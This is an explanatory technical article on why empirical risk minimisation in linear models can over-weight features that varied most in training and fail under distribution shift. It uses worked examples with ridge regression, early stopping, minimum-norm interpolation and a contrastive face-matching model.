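# Why empirical risk minimisation can over-weight features that vary most in training, and fail under distribution shift, in linear models

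## What are empirical risk minimisation, feature variance and distribution shift?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to fit a model to data. It chooses, from all models of a given form, the one with the lowest average error on the training examples. This method is sound when the model is used on examples from the same source as the training examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the two sources, and under it a model can fit its training data as well as its form allows and still predict badly. One cause is how much each feature (each measured property of an input) varied during training. Linear models are simple enough to work out on paper how a feature's variance affects its weight in the model, and how that weight leads to error.

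A face-matching system decides whether two photographs show the same person. Slavutsky and Benjamini (2023), in *Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning*, used ERM to train one on photographs of celebrities, 95% of whom did not have blond hair, and then tested it where 95% of the people were blond. They measured the AUC, which here is the probability that the system places two photographs of one person closer together than two photographs of different people; chance is 0.5. The AUC was 0.826 when the mix of hair colours matched training and 0.666 when it was reversed, even though the training had run as intended.

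### Fitting a linear model

That system was a neural network, whose workings are hard to take apart. A linear model only multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. With features x₁ to xₚ and weights w₁ to wₚ, its prediction is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ.

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek et al., 2025) mentions models that predict electricity demand from time of use, temperature and humidity, and fail once the climate changes or renewable energy spreads. In a linear version, the weight on humidity is how much predicted demand rises for each extra unit of humidity.

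A loss is a number for how wrong a single prediction is. In regression, where the label y is itself a number, the usual choice is the squared loss (y − w·x)². The risk of a model is its expected loss, meaning the average over the entire distribution that produces the examples. Nobody can compute the risk directly, because nobody has the entire distribution. What one has is n training examples, and the average loss on those is the empirical risk:

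(1/n) Σₖ (y⁽ᵏ⁾ − w·x⁽ᵏ⁾)², where k runs over the training examples.

ERM picks the weights that minimise this average. Vapnik set out the principle in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* (1991) and noted that ordinary least squares is an instance of it. He argued that if the empirical risk is close to the true risk for every model in the chosen set at once, the model that minimises the empirical risk must nearly minimise the true risk. Under suitable conditions, the two risks do become this close as the examples accumulate. The argument assumes that the examples come independently from a distribution that is "fixed but unknown". The distribution can be unknown, but it has to stay the same after training for the argument to apply. If it changes, the empirical risk may still be an excellent estimate of the training risk, but the model will be used under the new distribution,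 where its risk may be different.

In matching, the answer concerns a pair of inputs, so the set-up changes slightly. Slavutsky and Benjamini's solvable model multiplies each coordinate of an input by its own weight wᵢ, and the distance between inputs z and z′ is the sum of wᵢ²(zᵢ − z′ᵢ)². The larger a coordinate's weight, the more a difference on that coordinate adds to the distance. The contrastive loss favours small distances between inputs from the same class and large distances between inputs from different classes. Minimising this loss is still ERM, with pairs as the training examples.

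### Variance, covariance and feature groups

The variance of a feature is its average squared distance from its mean. If we first subtract each feature's mean, the variance of feature xᵢ is the average of xᵢ². The covariance matrix is then a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the average of xᵢxⱼ. The diagonal entries are the variances, and the off-diagonal entries show which pairs of features tend to rise and fall together.

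Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, study regression where the covariance matrix is diagonal both in training and at test, with training variances λ₁, λ₂, … and test variances λ̃₁, λ̃₂, …. Real features are nearly always correlated, but rotating the axes can make any single covariance matrix diagonal. The assumption is therefore that the same rotation works for both matrices. After this rotation, a "feature" may be a combination of raw measurements.

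A feature's variance depends on its units. Temperature in Fahrenheit has 3.24 times the variance of the same temperature in Celsius, and the matching weight shrinks to compensate. The ratio of a feature's test variance to its training variance, λ̃ᵢ/λᵢ, does not depend on units, because changing them multiplies both variances by the same factor. Rescaling every feature to unit variance in training therefore leaves the ratio unchanged.

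Tracking every λ separately is impractical with thousands of features, so theorists usually work with feature groups, which are sets of coordinates that share one variance in training and one at test. Each group appears as a block of equal numbers on the diagonal of the covariance matrix. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) uses a family of covariance matrices with two such blocks. In one member of this family, a third of the features have training variance 2 and the rest have training variance ½, so the average variance is 1. One possible shift lowers the first group's variance to ⅓ and raises the second's to 4/3, which reverses their order but keeps the average at 1. The ratios of test variance to training variance are then 1/6 and 8/3. The set of features and their total variance are unchanged, but most of the variance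 now comes from the features that varied less in training.

### Three kinds of shift

Researchers classify distribution shifts by which part of the distribution changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and label stays fixed. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs, with no drawings, and tested on drawings of dogs. The correct label for a drawing of a dog is still "dog".

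The dog example also shows a limit of the definition. If the training data contain no drawings, the training distribution does not determine how a drawing would be labelled, so it makes little sense to ask whether the relation between drawing and label "stayed the same". Chen and Xia (2026) prove this in general in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*: when test inputs fall outside the range of the training inputs, the usual measure of change in the relation can take arbitrary values. Linear regression mostly avoids this problem by assuming that one linear rule holds everywhere. Part of the problem remains when a feature has zero variance in training, because the training data then contain no information about the feature's true weight, even though that weight exists.

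Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Sebastian Raschka's textbook *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of spam filtering, where the definition of spam may change over the years, so that the same email would later receive a different label. Tamang and colleagues also use the term for the arrival of entirely new classes, such as a fox shown to a classifier of cats and dogs, which is a rather different problem.

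The face-matching case is an example of class distribution shift. Each person is a class, and the people at test are new. People come in types, such as blond and not blond, and the mix of types changes between training and test, while the distribution of photographs of any given person stays the same. This differs from label shift, which the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes as a change in how common the labels are while the inputs for each label look the same. Discussions of label shift normally assume a fixed list of classes, whereas a matching system has to distinguish people who were not in its training data.

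When the inputs are pairs of photographs, class distribution shift changes the relation between input and label as well as the distribution of inputs, so it is not quite covariate shift. Suppose that half of all pairs show the same person and that only hair colour is visible. If 5% of people are blond, both photographs show blond hair in 5% of same-person pairs but in only 0.25% of different-person pairs, a ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of a match. If 95% of people are blond, the figures are 95% and about 90%, so two blond heads are almost no evidence either way. The same pair of photographs supports a different answer in the second population, although nothing about any individual has changed.

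The mixture of types also determines how much a feature varies across classes. In one simulation by Slavutsky and Benjamini, the class averages of some features have variance 2 among classes of one type and 0.1 among classes of the other. When the first type makes up 90% of the classes, the variance over all class averages is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.81. When its share falls to 10%, the variance is 0.29. A second group of features has the opposite pattern, so it varies more when the first group varies less. Features that separate classes of the more common type in training well are called majority features, and those that do so for the rarer type are called minority features. A third group, the shared features, separates classes of both types, and its variance does not depend on the mixture.

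### What a wrong weight costs

For regression under covariate shift, a short formula connects weights, variances and error. Suppose the labels follow a linear rule, y = w*·x + ε, where w* stands for the true weights and ε is noise that averages zero whatever the input. A model with fitted weights w then misses by ε − (w − w*)·x. Square this and average over the test distribution. The product of the noise with the second term averages to zero. So do the products of different features, since the features are uncorrelated. What remains is the variance of the noise, which even the true weights cannot avoid, plus a sum with one term per feature. That sum is the excess test error:

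excess test error = Σᵢ λ̃ᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)².

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, state the same result in matrix form, with a factor of ½ by convention. Replacing λ̃ᵢ with the training variances λᵢ gives the excess error on fresh data from the training distribution.

An error in a feature's weight increases the loss by the square of that error times the feature's variance. If the feature does not vary, even a large error in its weight does not make the predictions worse. Once the feature starts to vary, the same error increases the loss in proportion to the variance.

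To see what this can do, take a demand model with two features, temperature and humidity, and let both true weights be 1. (The numbers are invented.) The training data come from a dry inland region where temperature has variance 4 and humidity has variance 0.01. At test, on the coast, the two variances are the other way round. Compare a model that ignores humidity altogether with one that has the humidity weight right and the temperature weight slightly off:

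| Weights (temperature, humidity) | Excess error inland | Excess error on the coast |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 4 |
| (0.9, 1) | 0.04 | 0.0001 |

The first model has the lower inland risk, so it is the better choice for inland use. On the coast, however, its excess error is 40,000 times that of the second. More data from the same inland region would still favour the first model.

The formula is valid only if the same w* is best for both the training and test distributions. This is guaranteed when the true relation is linear, but not otherwise. Suppose y = x³ and x is Gaussian with mean zero and variance λ. The best straight-line fit then has slope 3λ, so the best slope changes with the variance even though the relation between x and y stays the same. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) therefore defines the best linear model by the test inputs, and equates it with the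 true one only when the linear form is correct. Under concept shift, the true weights themselves change. Mallinar and colleagues show that this adds a separate term to the error, equal to the squared change in the true weights, weighted by the test variances. That term would remain even if training perfectly recovered the true weights for the training distribution.

Where the formula applies, the true weights w* have zero excess error whatever the feature variances are, so any method that found them would be safe against every covariate shift of this kind. Least squares finds them, given unlimited data, a correct linear form and at least a little variation in each feature. Regression failures must therefore come from whatever keeps the fitted weights away from w*, and an error in the weight of a feature that hardly varied in training adds very little to the training risk. In the matching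 model of Slavutsky and Benjamini, unlimited data do not remove the problem. Even the weights that exactly minimise the expected training loss can favour the majority features and separate people poorly once the mixture flips.

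## When does a feature's variance affect the weight it is given?

A feature's variance doesn't affect its weight when least squares has unlimited data and the true relation is linear. The excess training error, Σᵢ λᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)², has no negative terms, so if every λᵢ is positive, it is lowest only at w = w*.

The variances determine how steeply the error rises around w*, but not where the minimum lies. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, argues this for each input separately, for any model fitted by maximum likelihood. In the linear case, the expected squared error at a given x is the noise variance plus ((w − w*)·x)², and w* minimises this at every x. It therefore also minimises the average error, however often each x occurs.

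The formula for a single weight shows the same thing. When the features are uncorrelated, least squares divides each feature's covariance with the label by the feature's variance:

wᵢ = cov(xᵢ, y)/λᵢ = λᵢwᵢ*/λᵢ = wᵢ*.

A feature that varies more also has a larger covariance with the label, and the division cancels this out.

With finite data the weights are noisy, but least squares is still hard to improve on under covariate shift if the model's form is correct. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that, given enough training examples, no method that learns from those examples can improve on maximum likelihood's worst-case test error by more than a constant factor. With Gaussian noise, maximum likelihood is least squares. In one of the paper's examples, d features have mean zero and variance 1 in training,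 then mean vector a and variance s at test. With n training examples, the excess test error is at most a constant times (‖a‖² + s·d)/n, up to a logarithmic factor. A large shift makes this bound larger, but it still falls in proportion to 1/n.

A feature's variance affects its weight only when something prevents the cancellation. Penalties, early stopping and a shortage of examples can all do this, but their effects fade as data accumulate, provided that the penalty shrinks and training runs for longer. Even with unlimited data, variance still affects the weight when the relation between the features and the target is curved, or when the data come from several populations that need different weights.

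### Penalties on large weights

Dividing by the variance makes least squares unreliable on small samples. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026), a paper on linear models that extract information from a neural network's internal activations, works through the arithmetic. If a feature has no relation to the label, their covariance is zero in expectation, but in a sample of n examples it is typically about σₓσ_y/√n, where σₓ and σ_y are the standard deviations of the feature and the label. Dividing by σₓ² gives a weight of about σ_y/(σₓ√n). With 100 examples and σ_y = 1, that is 0.1 for a feature with standard deviation 1, but 10 for a feature with standard deviation 0.01. Plain least squares on a small sample therefore tends to put too much weight on the features that vary least, rather than those that vary most.

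Ridge regression prevents this by adding a penalty, α Σᵢ wᵢ², to the average loss. Suppose again that the features are uncorrelated and that there are enough data for sample averages to match expectations. Setting the derivative with respect to wᵢ to zero gives λᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*) + αwᵢ = 0, and so

wᵢ = wᵢ* × λᵢ/(λᵢ + α).

The divisor is now λᵢ + α, so the variance no longer cancels. A feature whose variance is far above α keeps nearly all of its true weight, and one whose variance is far below α loses nearly all of it.

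For example, let both true weights be 1, let the training variances be 2 and 0.1, and let the penalty be 0.5. The fitted weights are 2/2.5 = 0.80 and 0.1/0.6 = 0.17. Raising a weight from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to the penalty term in either case, but it lowers the training risk by 2 for the first feature and by only 0.1 for the second. The excess error in training is

2 × 0.20² + 0.1 × 0.83² = 0.15.

If the two variances then change places, the same weights give

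0.1 × 0.20² + 2 × 0.83² = 1.39.

The variance of the signal w*·x is 2.1 both before and after the swap, which is also the excess error of a model that always predicts zero. The ridge model's excess error is 7% of this variance in training and 66% after the swap. Nearly all of the excess error after the swap comes from the feature that hardly varied in training.

In ridge regression, a feature's variance determines how much the penalty shrinks its true weight. *Pretty Linear Liars* points out that as the penalty grows without limit, each feature's weight becomes proportional to its covariance with the label, which here is λᵢwᵢ*. A feature with a true weight of zero gets no weight, however large its variance.

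Unlike least squares, ridge regression also depends on the features' units. If we rescale both features in the example to unit variance before fitting, the penalty multiplies both weights by 1/1.5. Both weights are then 0.67 in the original units, and the excess error is 0.23 before and after the swap. Without rescaling, it was lower in training, at 0.15, but much higher after the swap, at 1.39. When the raw features are correlated, rescaling each one separately is not enough, because some combinations of them can still have much lower variance than others.

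Whether this shrinkage is a mistake depends on what one knows about the true weights. *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift* (Lei, Hu and Lee, 2021) considers true weights drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance r². Among all estimators that are linear in the labels, ridge regression with penalty σ²/(n r²) then has the lowest average test error, where σ² is the noise variance. This holds whatever the test variances are, so knowing them would not improve the average result. The training data contain little information about the weight of a feature that hardly varied, so under these assumptions the best guess is close to zero.

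A feature's test variance can affect its weight when the aim is to minimise worst-case error. Lei and colleagues also derived the linear estimator with the smallest worst-case error over all true weight vectors up to a given size. When the training and test covariance matrices are diagonal in the same axes, this estimator shrinks the weights of features with small test variance the most. In one of their examples, even the best-tuned ridge penalty gives a worst-case error larger than this estimator's by a factor that grows at least as fast as the fourth root of the number of features.

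If the penalty is set to its right value, σ²/(n r²), the effect fades as the number of examples n grows. With r² = 1 and a noise variance of 50, the right penalty is 0.5 for 100 examples and 0.005 for 10,000. A feature receives half of its true weight when the penalty equals its variance, which happens at 25 examples for the feature with variance 2 and at 500 for the feature with variance 0.1. If an engineer instead keeps the penalty at 0.5 as n grows, the weight on the feature with variance 0.1 stays at 0.17. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, cite a substantial body of work that found that ridge regression in general learns the directions with larger variance first.

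### Stopping gradient descent early

Gradient descent starts with all weights at zero and repeatedly moves them a small step in the direction that reduces the training loss fastest. For uncorrelated features, each step with step size η changes a weight by

ηλᵢ(wᵢ* − wᵢ),

so it closes a fraction ηλᵢ of the remaining gap. After t steps the weight is

wᵢ = wᵢ* × [1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ].

With a step size of 0.1 and the variances from the ridge example, each step closes 20% of the gap between the first feature's weight and its true value, but only 1% of the gap for the second. The first weight comes within 1% of its true value after 21 steps, and the second after 459. If training stops in between, the second feature is still under-weighted.

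| Fit | Weights | Excess error in training | Excess error after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict zero | (0, 0) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Ridge, penalty 0.5 | (0.80, 0.17) | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| Gradient descent, 20 steps | (0.99, 0.18) | 0.07 | 1.34 |
| Ridge, penalty 0.005 | (0.998, 0.95) | 0.0002 | 0.005 |
| Gradient descent, 500 steps | (1.00, 0.99) | 0.000004 | 0.00009 |

The second and third rows are similar because stopping gradient descent early amounts to a ridge penalty that is heavier on the features that vary less. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, matched ridge regression to gradient descent by setting the penalty equal to 1/(ηt), which is 0.5 after 20 steps of size 0.1. They also proved that the weights at every step exactly solve a penalised least-squares problem in which each direction has its own penalty, λᵢ/[(1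 − ηλᵢ)⁻ᵗ − 1]. After 20 steps, this penalty is 0.02 for the feature with variance 2 and 0.45 for the feature with variance 0.1.

Ali and colleagues showed that, in the limit of very small steps, the error of the early-stopped weights is at most 1.69 times that of the matching ridge fit. The same bound holds for prediction error on new inputs, averaged over true weights that favour no direction. The new inputs can have any covariance matrix, so this second result covers covariate shift.

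*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) drops the condition that the true weights favour no direction. It shows that on a broad class of linear problems, well-timed early stopping has at most a constant multiple of ridge regression's error, and on some problems far less. But the paper compares error on the training distribution, and an advantage there need not carry over to a shifted one. In the table, 20 steps of gradient descent have less than half the training error of the matching ridge fit, but only 4% less error after the swap.

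Early stopping, like a penalty, limits overfitting to noise, and it is needed less as the number of examples n grows. If the number of steps grows in proportion to n, 1/(ηt) shrinks at the same rate as the best ridge penalty. With more data but the same number of steps, the second weight would stay at 0.18.

### More features than examples

An overparameterised model has more weights than training examples, so many weight vectors usually fit the data exactly. The minimum-norm interpolator is the one with the smallest Σᵢ wᵢ². Its weights depend on how much each feature varies, even without an explicit penalty or early stopping.

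A single observation is enough to show this. Let the true weights be (1, 1), and let the one training example be x = (2, 0.5) with no noise, so that y = 2.5. Every pair of weights with 2w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 2.5 fits it exactly. The smallest pair is

w = x × y/‖x‖² = (2, 0.5) × 2.5/4.25 ≈ (1.18, 0.29).

The model's weights have a squared size of 1.47, compared with 2 for the true weights. The first weight is too large and the second too small, because on the training example a unit of weight on the first feature changes the prediction four times as much as a unit on the second. The two errors cancel on that example, but on a new input x = (0.5, 2) the model predicts 1.18, when the correct answer is again 2.5.

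Longer training does not help. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so gradient descent that starts from zero can only reach linear combinations of those inputs. In the example, the weights stay in the ratio 4 to 1 throughout training. Wu and colleagues note that gradient descent on an overparameterised linear regression converges to the minimum-norm solution. A second noiseless observation that is not a multiple of the first would help, because the two observations would give two equations that determine both weights.

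With thousands of features, the effect resembles a ridge penalty. Mallinar and colleagues describe the case where a few features have high variance and a very large number have low variance. The interpolator then shrinks the weights of the high-variance features roughly as ridge regression would, with a penalty that, in the notation used here, is about the total variance of the other features divided by n. For example, 10,000 features with variance 0.01 each have a total variance of 100, so with 200 training examples they act like a penalty of about 0.5. A feature with variance 2 would keep about 80% of its true weight, even though no explicit penalty was applied. The low-variance features receive almost none of their true weights. The implied penalty falls as n grows, as long as the number of features does not grow with it.

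### Straight lines fitted to curves

When the true relation is curved, a linear model is misspecified and its best slope changes with the variance of the inputs, as it did for y = x³. For Gaussian inputs, the best slope equals the curve's average slope over those inputs.

Suppose y = sin x, with x averaging zero. The curve has slope 1 at zero, then flattens and turns down further out. If x has variance 0.1, nearly all inputs lie on the steep part and the best line has slope 0.95. If x has variance 2, the best slope is 0.37. A line with slope 0.95 fits well when the variance is 0.1, but when the variance is 2 its mean squared error is 0.90, compared with 0.49 for predicting zero everywhere and 0.22 for the best line.

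More training data from the narrow range would still give a slope of 0.95. A larger variance lowers the weight here but raised it for the cubic curve. Misspecification therefore makes weights depend on variance, but it does not consistently give more weight to the features that vary most.

In *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, Shimodaira (2000) showed that the best way to weight training examples depends on whether the model is correct. If it is correct, equal weights are best as the sample grows. If it is misspecified, the best choice in the limit is to weight each example by the density of its input at test divided by its density in training. For moderate samples, the best weighting lies between these extremes, because unequal weights make the estimate noisier.

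Later work extends this contrast beyond straight lines. Ge and colleagues proved that in some misspecified cases unweighted maximum likelihood converges to the wrong answer for the test distribution, while the weighted version converges to the right one. *Computational Efficiency under Covariate Shift in Kernel Ridge Regression* (Della Vecchia, De Vito and colleagues, 2025) summarises similar findings for kernel ridge regression, which applies a ridge penalty to a large, often infinite, set of nonlinear features. If those features can express the true relation and the test inputs are not too rare in training, an unweighted fit with a suitable penalty achieves the best possible worst-case rate of convergence. If the features cannot express the true relation, the unweighted fit need not approach the best available model, even with unlimited examples.

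How much this matters in practice depends on how nearly correct the model is. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are flexible enough to be approximately well specified, and Liu and colleagues make a similar argument about high-dimensional linear regression. This argument has some merit, but a linear model becomes more flexible by gaining features, such as squares and products of the original ones. Once the features outnumber the examples, the data no longer determine the weights, and each feature's variance matters again, as in the one-observation example. Adding features can replace an error that would persist however much data we had with one that more data would remove, but removing it may take a very large number of examples.

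### One set of weights for several populations

A linear rule can also hold exactly within each of several populations and still fail for the whole, if the rules differ and the model has only one set of weights. With one feature that has the same mean in every population, least squares on the pooled data gives

w = Σ_g p_g λ_g w_g* / Σ_g p_g λ_g,

where p_g is the share of the examples that come from population g, λ_g is the feature's variance there, and w_g* is its true weight there. The fitted weight is an average of the true ones, in which each population counts in proportion to its share times its variance.

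Suppose an electricity company fits one demand model to two towns. In the first, where most homes have air conditioning, the true weight on temperature is 1 and temperature has variance 2. In the second, temperature has no effect on demand and has variance 0.1. If each town supplies half of the examples, the pooled weight is 2/2.1 = 0.95, which is close to the first town's true weight but far from the second's, which is 0. Even if the first town supplied only 10% of the examples, the pooled weight would be 0.69. With equal shares, the second town's excess error is only 0.09 during training, because temperature hardly varies there, but it rises to 1.81 if the town's temperature variance later rises to 2.

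These figures assume unlimited data, so collecting more from the same mixture would not change them. A model given the town each example came from could use a separate weight for each town, and in that sense the pooled model is misspecified.

The harm comes from the difference between the rules, not from pooling itself. In *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*, Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026) studied data from clusters that differ only in their inputs and share one linear rule. When they treated the true weights as random, a single ridge regression fitted to all the data with the best penalty always predicted better than a combination of separately tuned fits, one per cluster. Slavutsky and Benjamini's matching model has no such shared rule. Its two types of class need different weights, and the training mixture determines the compromise between them.

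## Why does training on a mixture of classes favour the majority's features?

Slavutsky and Benjamini's model is a simplified version of face matching, in which the task is to decide whether two inputs belong to the same class. Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun framed the problem this way in *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification* because an ordinary classifier needs training photographs of everyone it must recognise. Their network turned each photograph into a short vector and compared photographs by the distance between their vectors. On one face database, they tested it on 40 people who had not appeared in training.

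The solvable model replaces the photographs with Gaussian vectors and the network with one weight per feature. We can then calculate the weights that minimise the expected loss instead of estimating them by training on a sample.

### Two types of class

Each class has a centre, a vector with one number per feature. An input from that class is the centre plus independent Gaussian noise of variance ν_z on every feature. In face matching, the centre would be a person's typical appearance, and the noise would be the differences between photographs of that person.

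The centres are also Gaussian, with mean zero. How much they vary on a feature depends on the type of class and on the feature's group:

| Feature group | Number of features | Variance of centres, majority type | Variance of centres, minority type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | d₀ | ν₀ | ν₀ |
| Majority | d₁ | ν⁺ | ν⁻ |
| Minority | d₂ | ν⁻ | ν⁺ |

Here ν⁻ < ν_z ≤ ν₀ < ν⁺. A feature separates classes well if their centres differ along it by more than the noise. Majority features and minority features therefore each separate classes of one type very well and classes of the other type hardly at all, while shared features work moderately well for both.

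In training, a share ρ of the classes, well above half, belongs to the majority type. At test, that type's share is well below half, and nothing else changes. "Majority type" always means the type that was more common in training, even at test. Slavutsky and Benjamini also assume that nobody knows which attribute defines the types, so an engineer cannot fit separate weights to each.

### The distance and the loss

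If we write Aᵢ for the squared weight wᵢ², the model's distance between two inputs is

D = Σᵢ Aᵢ(zᵢ − z′ᵢ)².

This is the simplest case of what metric learning calls a Mahalanobis distance. These quadratic distances attracted interest because they are simple and amount to a linear projection of the data, according to *A Survey on Metric Learning for Feature Vectors and Structured Data* (2013). In general they also include products of the differences on two features, but such products would not help here. Reversing the sign of one feature leaves the distribution of pairs unchanged but reverses the sign of every product that involves that feature. Because the loss is convex in the coefficients, averaging the original distance with the reversed one cannot increase the expected loss, and those products cancel in the average.

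Swapping two features of the same group also leaves the distribution unchanged, so by the same argument all features in a group can have the same squared weight. That leaves three unknowns: A₀ for each shared feature, A₁ for each majority feature and A₂ for each minority feature.

The loss is D² for a pair from the same class and (m − D)² for a pair from different classes, where m is a fixed target distance called the margin. Half the pairs are of each kind. With the first term alone, setting every weight to zero would minimise the loss, because every distance would then be zero. Chopra and colleagues called this a "catastrophic collapse" and explained that a loss needs a second term, for different-class pairs, to prevent it.

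The usual contrastive loss, introduced by Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006) in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*, penalises different-class pairs only when they are closer than a margin, m. Slavutsky and Benjamini trained their neural networks with this cut-off, known as a hinge, but left it out of the solvable model. Without the hinge, a different-class pair at distance 1.5m has the same loss as one at 0.5m, so the loss also penalises pairs that are unusually well separated. In the worked example below, this affects about a fifth of the different-class pairs in which both classes are of the majority type.

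Dropping the hinge makes the expected loss a quadratic function of the squared weights, so one can minimise it exactly. Slavutsky and Benjamini also chose a squared distance for D because it simplifies the averages. Chopra and colleagues had advised against squared distances in training because the gradient vanishes when photographs of two different people map to nearly the same point, and gradient descent may get stuck there. This does not matter when one can solve for the minimum directly.

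### What Slavutsky and Benjamini proved

Their Proposition 1 concerns the weights that minimise the expected training loss. If the majority type makes up more than half of the training classes, and the numbers of majority and minority features satisfy a condition that depends on the variances, then

d₁A₁ ≥ d₂A₂.

Under the proposition, the majority features together receive at least as much squared weight as the minority features together. It compares totals because many features with small weights can still separate classes reasonably well when combined. It does not give the size of the difference or rank the shared features.

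The size condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the inequality also holds in the worked example below, which does not meet the condition. We need the weights themselves to show this and to find out how large the difference is.

### Solving for the weights

Consider the difference between two inputs on a single feature from group g. If the inputs belong to the same class, they have the same centre, so only the noise remains, and the difference has variance 2ν_z. If they belong to different classes, the variances of the two centres add to this. Call the total V_g. For a majority feature, its value depends on the types of the two classes:

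- 2ν_z + 2ν⁺ if both are of the majority type, which has probability ρ²;
- 2ν_z + ν⁺ + ν⁻ if there is one of each, which has probability 2ρ(1 − ρ);
- 2ν_z + 2ν⁻ if both are of the minority type, which has probability (1 − ρ)².

For a minority feature, ν⁺ and ν⁻ change places. For a shared feature, V₀ is always 2ν_z + 2ν₀.

The loss contains D and D², so we need the averages of both. Once the types are fixed, the differences on separate features are independent Gaussians, and a Gaussian with mean zero and variance V has an average fourth power of 3V². This gives

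average of D = Σ_g d_g A_g V_g,

average of D² = (Σ_g d_g A_g V_g)² + 2 Σ_g d_g A_g² V_g².

The second line is the squared mean distance plus the variance of the distance. For same-class pairs, the formulas are the same with 2ν_z in place of every V_g.

Now average over the types, writing E[·] for that average, and set the derivative of the expected loss with respect to one feature's squared weight to zero. For each group g,

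A_g(8ν_z² + 2E[V_g²]) + Σ_h d_h A_h(4ν_z² + E[V_g V_h]) = m E[V_g],

where h runs over all three groups. These are three linear equations in three unknowns. Changing the margin m multiplies all three squared weights by the same factor, so it has no effect on how the weight is divided.

The right-hand side is the benefit of giving the feature weight, because weight moves different-class pairs apart, towards the margin. This benefit is larger for features on which the training classes differ more. The first term on the left is a penalty for the random variation that a large weight on any single feature adds to the distance D.

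The sum on the left measures overlap with the other features. Some of this overlap comes from same-class pairs, whose distance should be zero but grows with every additional weight. The rest comes from different-class pairs. If other features already separate such a pair by almost the margin, adding another feature helps less.

Slavutsky and Benjamini derive their solution in the same way, but in the version printed in their appendix, one term in two of the coefficients is twice as large as their gradients imply. With the numbers below, the printed version incorrectly gives the shared features the largest weights.

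### A worked example

Slavutsky and Benjamini's simulations use ν_z = ν₀ = 1, ν⁺ = 2 and ν⁻ = 0.1, with 5 shared, 10 majority and 10 minority features. Take the same values, a majority share of 0.9 and a margin of 1. Of the different-class pairs in training, 81% consist of two majority-type classes, 18% are mixed and 1% consist of two minority-type classes. For a majority feature, V₁ is 6, 4.1 and 2.2 in these three cases, so

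E[V₁] = 0.81 × 6 + 0.18 × 4.1 + 0.01 × 2.2 = 5.62.

The same calculation gives 2.58 for a minority feature, and for a shared feature the value is always 4. After working out the averages of the squares and products too, the three equations are

140.0 A₀ + 264.8 A₁ + 143.2 A₂ = 4

132.4 A₀ + 434.8 A₁ + 178.5 A₂ = 5.62

71.6 A₀ + 178.5 A₁ + 135.7 A₂ = 2.58.

Their solution is:

| | Shared | Majority | Minority |
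|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Average V_g in training | 4 | 5.62 | 2.58 |
| Squared weight per feature | 0.0086 | 0.0095 | 0.0020 |
| Group's share of all squared weight | 27% | 60% | 13% |

Each majority feature gets 4.7 times the squared weight of a minority feature, although its average V_g is only 2.2 times as large. A shared feature gets nearly as much squared weight as a majority feature.

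With these weights, the mean distance is 0.316 for same-class pairs and 0.757 for different-class pairs, a ratio of 2.40. The expected loss is 0.122, compared with 0.5 if all the weights were zero. A perfect distance, equal to 0 for every same-class pair and 1 for every different-class pair, would have a loss of zero.

### Why the minority features get so little

It is tempting to conclude that a feature gets more weight simply because it varies more. That is not true of a feature on its own. If the model had only one feature, the equation would reduce to

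A = mE[V]/(12ν_z² + 3E[V²]),

which is 0.052 for a majority feature, 0.067 for a shared one and 0.076 for a minority one. The minority feature would get the most weight, because small differences need a larger multiplier to bring distances anywhere near the margin. The order reverses in the full model because the features compete.

If the model uses only the shared and majority features, their best squared weights are 0.0097 and 0.0100, and the expected training loss is 0.123. When a minority feature is added, the benefit term on the right-hand side of its equation is 2.58, but overlap with the features already in use cancels 2.47 of that, or 96%. Adding all ten minority features lowers the loss by only 0.001.

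If we leave out the majority features instead, the loss is 0.191. The benefit term for a majority feature is 5.62, and overlap with the other two groups cancels 74% of it. Adding the ten majority features therefore lowers the loss by 0.069, far more than the minority features did.

The two groups differ so much because same-class pairs limit how much weight the model can use. A unit of squared weight on any feature adds 2 to the mean distance between inputs from the same class, which raises the loss. It also adds to the mean distance between inputs from different classes, which lowers the loss, by 5.62 for a majority feature, 4 for a shared feature and only 2.58 for a minority feature. Minority features therefore add the least distance between classes for the same increase within classes, even though they are excellent for telling two minority-type classes apart.

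Minority features have their full advantage only when both classes in a pair are of the minority type. One class in ten is of that type in training, so only one different-class pair in a hundred consists of two minority classes. When a pair has one class of each type, majority and minority features separate the classes equally well.

Minority features still get some weight because the noise a feature adds grows with the square of its weight. A very small weight adds almost no noise, so it helps if any of the feature's benefit remains after the overlap. In this example, no benefit remains once the majority type makes up more than about 96% of the training classes. The equations would then give the minority features a negative squared weight, which is impossible, so the best model gives them zero weight.

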